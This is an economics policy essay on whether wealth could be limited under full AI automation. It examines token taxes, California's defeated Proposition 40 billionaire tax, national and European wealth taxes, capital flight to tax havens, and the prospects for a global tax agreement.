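Several proposals would tax AI itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the billionaires John Arnold and Mark Cuban have put forward ideas including taxes on computing power and on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on each use of a model, which the seller would collect at the point of sale. A country could then tax AI used within its borders, even if the model ran abroad. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the tax could stifle innovation and that a tax on the amount of computation might work better.

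A token tax, which customers would pay according to how much AI they use, would raise money without limiting anyone's wealth. A shareholder who reinvests billions would owe nothing on them. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only consumers' use, because taxing businesses' use would distort production. That would make it a consumption tax on one kind of product.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the token tax to lose its effect on inequality over time. Under full automation, AI software can quickly spread to all available hardware, so chips and robots become the scarce input and their owners receive nearly all income. A tax on the software's earnings would then apply to a vanishing part of the economy. A tax on computers and robots would keep reducing income inequality, but in their model it leaves ownership unchanged.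 That last result depends on their assumption that all fortunes grow at the same pace, which would not hold under a steep tax on the largest fortunes because they would grow more slowly than the rest.

In the *AI 2040: Plan A* scenario, governments limit the total number of robots and total computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Growiec and colleagues think this would be harder to evade than a tax, because owners would have to pay before building anything. However, the limit applies to all owners combined, so one company could buy all the permits unless the auction also restricted how many each bidder could hold.

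## Whether a limit could be enacted and enforced

In November 2026, California voters rejected a one-time tax of 5 percent on billionaires' wealth. Most of the limits described so far would take much more than that every year.

### California's Proposition 40

A health care workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, put the tax on the ballot after Congress cut federal health spending in 2025. Galle, Gamage and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped draft the tax, describe its design in *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax*. It covered people worth more than $1 billion who lived in California on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote, so moving away after that date would not have exempted them. The rate rose from zero at $1 billion to 5 percent at $1.1 billion, and anyone worth more owed 5 percent of their whole fortune.

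The state would have valued each fortune at the end of 2026 and collected the tax in 2027. Taxpayers could have spread the payments over five years for an extra 15 percent of the bill. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), the official analysis for voters, the tax excluded most real estate, pensions and retirement accounts, and 90 percent of the money had to go to health care.

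The 5 percent tax on California billionaires' wealth would not have limited it for long. Their combined wealth grew by 30 percent in 2025, and at that pace they would have regained the 5 percent in a little over two months.

Hong (2026), in *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*, reports that wealthy opponents nevertheless spent $378.4 million to defeat the tax and promote two rival measures, while supporters raised $33.5 million. Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave about $102 million. The opponents spent less than 0.4 percent of the $100 billion that the drafters expected the tax to raise, so even a small chance of changing the result was worth the money to the people who would have paid the tax.

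Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, also opposed the tax, arguing that rich residents would take their businesses elsewhere. According to Time (2026), the union offered to withdraw the measure if he backed a 2 percent version, but he refused. He favors a national minimum tax on the very rich.

The tax lost by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. One of the rival measures, Proposition 42, passed narrowly, leading by 2.6 points with about 96 percent of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). The state has until December 11 to publish certified results. Proposition 42 amends the state constitution to forbid new taxes on financial assets and most retroactive taxes, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). The union plans to try again in 2028, but it would now have to persuade voters to repeal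 that ban.

In the same election, Californians approved Proposition 3, which makes permanent the higher income tax rates that the state introduced in 2012 for people earning more than about $371,000 a year. Croucher (2026), in *California’s Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox*, concludes that Californians are willing to tax the rich but weren't confident that the richest would stay in the state. Proposition 3 was also a smaller change, since it continued an existing tax. It does little to reduce the largest fortunes, because California's billionaires pay only about 0.2 percent of their wealth a year in state income tax, as they owe nothing on shares they don't sell.

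Nobody knows whether the money decided the result. In a poll that Newsweek reported in October, 45 percent of registered voters supported the billionaire tax, 43 percent opposed it and 12 percent were undecided. If the poll was accurate, most undecided voters voted no. An expensive campaign could explain that, but so could caution about a complicated measure on which economists disagreed.

### National proposals

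Sanders and Khanna's bill would tax billionaires nationwide at 5 percent a year. They estimate it would raise $4.4 trillion over a decade. The money would reverse $1.1 trillion in health care cuts and pay for benefits including $3,000 for each person in households earning up to $150,000.

A yearly tax can reduce an owner's stake in a company far more than a one-time tax at the same rate. Galle and colleagues note that Mark Zuckerberg could have paid the California tax by reducing his stake in Meta from 13.7 to 13 percent. If he sold 5 percent of his remaining shares every year, he would own 8.2 percent of the company after ten years and 4.9 percent after twenty.

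Even so, the revenue estimate implies that billionaires as a group would keep getting richer. They now own $8.2 trillion, and if that total stayed constant, a 5 percent annual tax would raise $4.1 trillion over ten years. The estimate is $300 billion higher, which is possible only if their combined wealth grows while they pay the tax. By Sanders and Khanna's figures, it grew by $1.5 trillion, or about 22 percent, in the year before the bill. A 5 percent tax would not stop fortunes from growing at that rate.

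A national wealth tax would be harder to escape than a state one, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. But courts might strike it down. The federal Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and lawyers disagree about whether a wealth tax is direct. States have clearer legal power to tax wealth. Galle and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't bind them, and they already tax homes and land.

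France has debated a milder tax. The economist Gabriel Zucman proposed that households with more than €100 million pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. Someone with €1 billion who already paid €5 million in income tax would owe another €15 million. The National Assembly approved the proposal in February 2025, the Senate rejected it in June, and the Assembly voted it down by 228 to 172 in October during the debate on the 2026 budget.

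In November 2025, about 78 percent of Swiss voters rejected a Young Socialists proposal to take 50 percent of inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs. Yet Switzerland has taxed wealth every year for generations, at moderate rates. Its voters seem to accept a tax that people can pay out of their investment returns, but not one that would force many owners to sell half of a family company.

### How much wealth taxes raise, and who leaves

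In the Cato Institute's *Failures of Wealth Taxation*, Michel and Edwards (2026) argue that wealth taxes raise little money, complicate the tax system, drive capital away and slow growth. European experience partly supports them. Nine of the twelve European countries with wealth taxes in 1990 had repealed them by 2025, according to the Hoover Institution's *Prop 40* (2026), a voter guide critical of the California tax.

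Galle and colleagues blame the repeals on loopholes, such as exemptions for private businesses and for wealth held in trusts. They cite Switzerland, where wealth taxes raised 3.9 percent of all tax revenue in 2018, and Norway, where the figure is a little over 1 percent. Both taxes raise modest sums, but they show that a wealth tax can last. Neither was meant to stop fortunes from growing, so they are weak evidence on whether a much higher rate would last.

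Estimates for Proposition 40 differ even on whether California would have gained. Croucher summarizes one by Hoover Institution economists Joshua Rauh and Benjamin Jaros that is more pessimistic than the institution's own voter guide.

| Estimate | Wealth tax collected | Effect on other revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Galle and colleagues | About $100 billion | Very small loss |
| Legislative Analyst’s Office | Tens of billions | Probably a loss of under $1 billion a year |
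| Hoover Institution | About $40 billion | Loss large enough to leave the state $25 billion worse off |
| Rauh and Jaros | About $30 billion | Loss large enough to leave the state $38.9 billion worse off |

Galle and colleagues start with the $2.18 trillion that Forbes attributes to California's billionaires. Five percent of that is $109 billion, and they subtract a tenth for avoidance. The critics subtract more, mainly for billionaires who have already left the state. By the Hoover Institution's count, at least six billionaires with a combined $536 billion, including Brin and his co-founder Larry Page, left in the 77 days between the filing of the measure and the residency date. Galle and colleagues doubt that many of these moves would count as a change of legal residence, which in California requires moving most of one's personal and business life, not just buying a house in Nevada.

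The critics' net losses also depend on how they value the distant future. If billionaires' departures cost the state L dollars a year in income tax, and this loss grows forever at rate g, its value today at a discount rate r is

L ÷ (r − g)

A loss that starts at $1 billion a year is worth $50 billion today if the discount rate is 2 points above the growth rate, but only $20 billion if it is 5 points above. The first figure would more than cancel the $40 billion in the Hoover Institution's estimate, and the second would cancel half of it. A tax can therefore appear to gain or lose money depending on the gap between the two rates, even if the same people leave.

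Some of the claimed losses look too large. A white paper from CalTax, a taxpayers' association that opposed the measure, cites an estimate that California would lose $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion a year. Zucman, Saez and a co-author estimate that billionaires pay a total of about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax. The higher loss is possible only if billionaires pay much more than this or if their departure would also reduce what other people and companies pay.

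The best evidence on departures comes from Scandinavia. Croucher describes a study published in October 2026 in the *American Economic Review*, which found that each percentage-point increase in the top wealth tax rate reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent. The effects on the wider economy were tiny, and investment fell by 0.07 percent. Leaving California is easier than leaving Sweden, since a Californian can move without leaving the country. But when California raised its top income tax rates in 2012, less than 1 percent of the affected households left the next year, according to Hoover Institution research.

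If each point of tax drives away a fraction b of the wealth that a government can tax, revenue at a rate of t points is proportional to

t × e^(−bt)

Revenue is highest when t equals 1 ÷ b. With a loss of 2 percent per point, b is 0.02 and revenue would peak at a rate of 50 percent. That is an upper bound at best, because the study counted taxpayers instead of their wealth, its tax rates were far lower, and people who stay may save less. The peak also depends heavily on mobility. If owners were ten times as responsive, it would fall to 5 percent.

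Averages are also a poor guide when a few people own most of the wealth. Brin, Page, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hold about 40 percent of the wealth of California's billionaires. A tax on so few people can succeed or fail because of where two or three of them live, and the problem would grow if ownership became more concentrated.

Proposition 40 dealt with people leaving to avoid the tax by using a residency date that had already passed. A government can't rely on that every year, since people who expect another tax can leave before the next date. The California Budget & Policy Center also thought opponents would likely challenge the date in court.

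### Valuing companies and paying without cash

To tax wealth, a government must value everything a person owns, including things nobody has tried to sell. Forbes estimates that 72 percent of California billionaires' wealth is in publicly traded shares, which have a market price every day. The main difficulty is valuing private companies, and many young AI companies are private.

Proposition 40 had a default formula, which Galle and colleagues say Switzerland has used for decades:

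value = the company's assets on its books + 7.5 × average yearly profit over three years

Under the formula, a company with $2 billion in assets and profits of $200 million a year would be valued at $3.5 billion. The formula would undervalue a startup with $500 million in assets and no profits if investors had just bought shares at a price that valued it at $20 billion, so the recent sale set a minimum value in such cases. Owners and the state could also use a different figure if they could show that it was more accurate. The Hoover Institution warned that the formula could still set a company's taxable value above its full value, and expected owners to fight it in court.

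The biggest argument was over how the tax treated votes. When a private company's founder had extra voting power, the formula assumed that the founder's share of the company was at least as large as their share of the votes. Suppose a founder has 20 percent of the profit rights and 60 percent of the votes, and other billionaires own the remaining 80 percent of the profit rights. The state would then tax the founder on 60 percent of the company and the others on 80 percent, for a total of 140 percent.

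Some opponents claimed that the rule would tax Page and Brin each on 30 percent of Google's parent company, Alphabet, or $1.2 trillion. Galle and colleagues reply that the rule did not apply to publicly traded companies such as Alphabet, in which each man's stake of about 3 percent was worth some $120 billion. Founders of private companies could submit an appraisal instead. These provisions answer the complaint about overcharging, but they mean that the tax largely ignored control, which matters most to people who want to limit wealth for political reasons.

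Appraisals would have been rushed, because the tax was due on April 15, 2027, three and a half months after the valuation date of December 31, 2026. CalTax objected that owners of assets that had never traded might have to value them before the state issued any rules for doing so.

A person can be worth billions and have very little cash. Proposition 40 let owners of startups and other assets that are hard to sell put off paying the tax until they sold shares or received dividends. Taxpayers who chose to pay in installments would have owed an extra 7.5 percent a year. Delay would be much more attractive under full automation, because someone earning 30 percent on the unpaid money would gain far more than the extra charge.

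A founder who puts off paying also takes a risk. Suppose a founder owes $500 million in tax on a stake worth $10 billion on the valuation date. If the shares lose 80 percent of their value before the founder can sell, the tax equals a quarter of what is left. Collecting the tax in stock, as Sanders's bill on AI companies would, avoids this because the government shares the loss.

Zuckerberg also prepared for the tax. According to Newsweek, Meta agreed in October 2026 to provide him with non-voting shares that he could sell to pay it, and in return he committed to stay in California for eight years, barring unforeseen circumstances. He could then have paid without giving up any control of the company. The deal shows that a shortage of cash need not make a wealth tax unworkable for the founder of a large public company, but also that such a founder could easily pay the tax and keep the power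 that came with the wealth.

### Why full automation could make enforcement harder

Investors care more about where they live than about where their machines are, which makes capital mobile. Trammell and Patel think this mobility is probably the main reason governments already tax income from capital at lower rates than wages. They expect capital to become even more mobile under full automation.

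Moving a factory is expensive, but an owner can let it wear out and build the next one abroad. How fast capital moves this way depends on the rate of return. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one country raises its tax, and the investor then puts all returns from both countries into the low-tax one. The table shows how long it takes for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country, assuming the machines in the high-tax country don't wear out.

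| Yearly return | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8 years |
| 10% | 4 years |
| 30% | 19 months |
| 100% | 7 months |

Machines that quickly become obsolete would speed this up further, because the high-tax country would also lose the capital it already had. Governments might still take as long to change a law as they do now. Proposition 40 took more than a year to go from first filing to a vote.

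Today, a factory needs workers, often with particular skills, so a country with a large educated population can tax companies fairly heavily before they leave. Automated factories could move to places where hardly anyone lives. Trammell and Patel add that new technology might let machines work in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction. Natural resources would still tie some production to particular places.

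Moving the machines abroad would save their owner nothing if the government taxed its residents on everything they owned anywhere in the world, as Proposition 40 tried to do. But the government would have to know who owned the machines and be able to make the owner pay. If both the owner and the assets were abroad, it might have no way to collect. A tax on people who leave would help only if the government collected it before they had moved everything out of reach.

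Governments can currently put pressure on tax havens because most havens have small populations and therefore small economies. Cutting off trade with a haven greatly harms its economy but has little effect on the rest of the world. Under full automation, a country's economy could grow as fast as it attracted capital, regardless of its population.

Suppose a haven starts with 1 percent of the world's capital, everyone reinvests all their returns, and investors in the rest of the world send half of their new investment to the haven. The haven would have more capital than all other countries combined after 28 years if the annual return is 5 percent, and in less than six years if it is 30 percent. By then, sanctions would hurt the other countries more than the haven, and the haven might be strong enough to threaten them militarily.

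Investors might be too nervous to let one haven hold most of the world's robots, because it could confiscate them and foreign owners would have nobody to protect them. They would probably prefer to spread their capital over several havens, and perhaps none of these would become strong enough to resist sanctions alone. As long as advanced chips come from a few suppliers, other governments could also block sales of them to a haven, at least until it could make its own.

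Greater mobility also lowers the tax rate that raises the most revenue. If owners became ten times as responsive to the tax as in the Scandinavian study, raising the rate above 5 percent would reduce revenue, but it takes a rate of nearly 17 percent to stop a fortune that gains 20 percent a year from growing. At that rate, a government acting alone would drive away most of the wealth it was trying to limit.

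### What an international agreement would require

Newsom argues that the rich would move to another state to avoid a state tax. They could also move abroad to avoid a national one, though that is harder, which is why Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital. Trammell and Patel think designing one that works might be the world's most pressing problem by then, and they have only a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments solve it.

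AI could make it easier to detect people evading a limit on wealth. Today an owner can hide assets behind a chain of trusts and companies in several countries, and investigators may need years to trace it. AI systems with access to the records could trace such chains continuously for every large fortune. Monitoring would work less well where governments refused to share their records, and owners could use equally capable systems to hide their assets.

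AI might also make threats more believable. A government that threatens to cut off trade with a haven would be tempted to back down, because its own people would suffer too. If it had handed the decision to an AI system that would carry out the threat regardless, the haven would have a strong reason to give in beforehand. But the haven could commit in the same way to ignoring all threats, and then both sides would suffer. An automatic penalty would also be dangerous if the monitoring was wrong.

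Even with perfect monitoring, governments would need to agree on what to monitor. They would have to value private companies in the same way, disclose who ultimately owned them, decide which country could tax a person who moved, and set a rule for machines at sea or in space. The minimum tax rate would also have to rise with returns.

The agreement would have to start early, while its members could still punish a country that stayed out. It would need to include both the United States and China, since either could become a haven for wealth if it refused to join.

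Poor countries might be the hardest to persuade to adopt a common minimum tax. Once cheap labor no longer helped them catch up, low taxes might be one of their few remaining ways to attract capital. They would have good reason to refuse unless they received a share of the revenue worth at least as much as the investment they gave up. Rich countries would therefore have to send much of the money abroad, and Trammell and Patel consider redistribution between countries even more utopian than a global tax.
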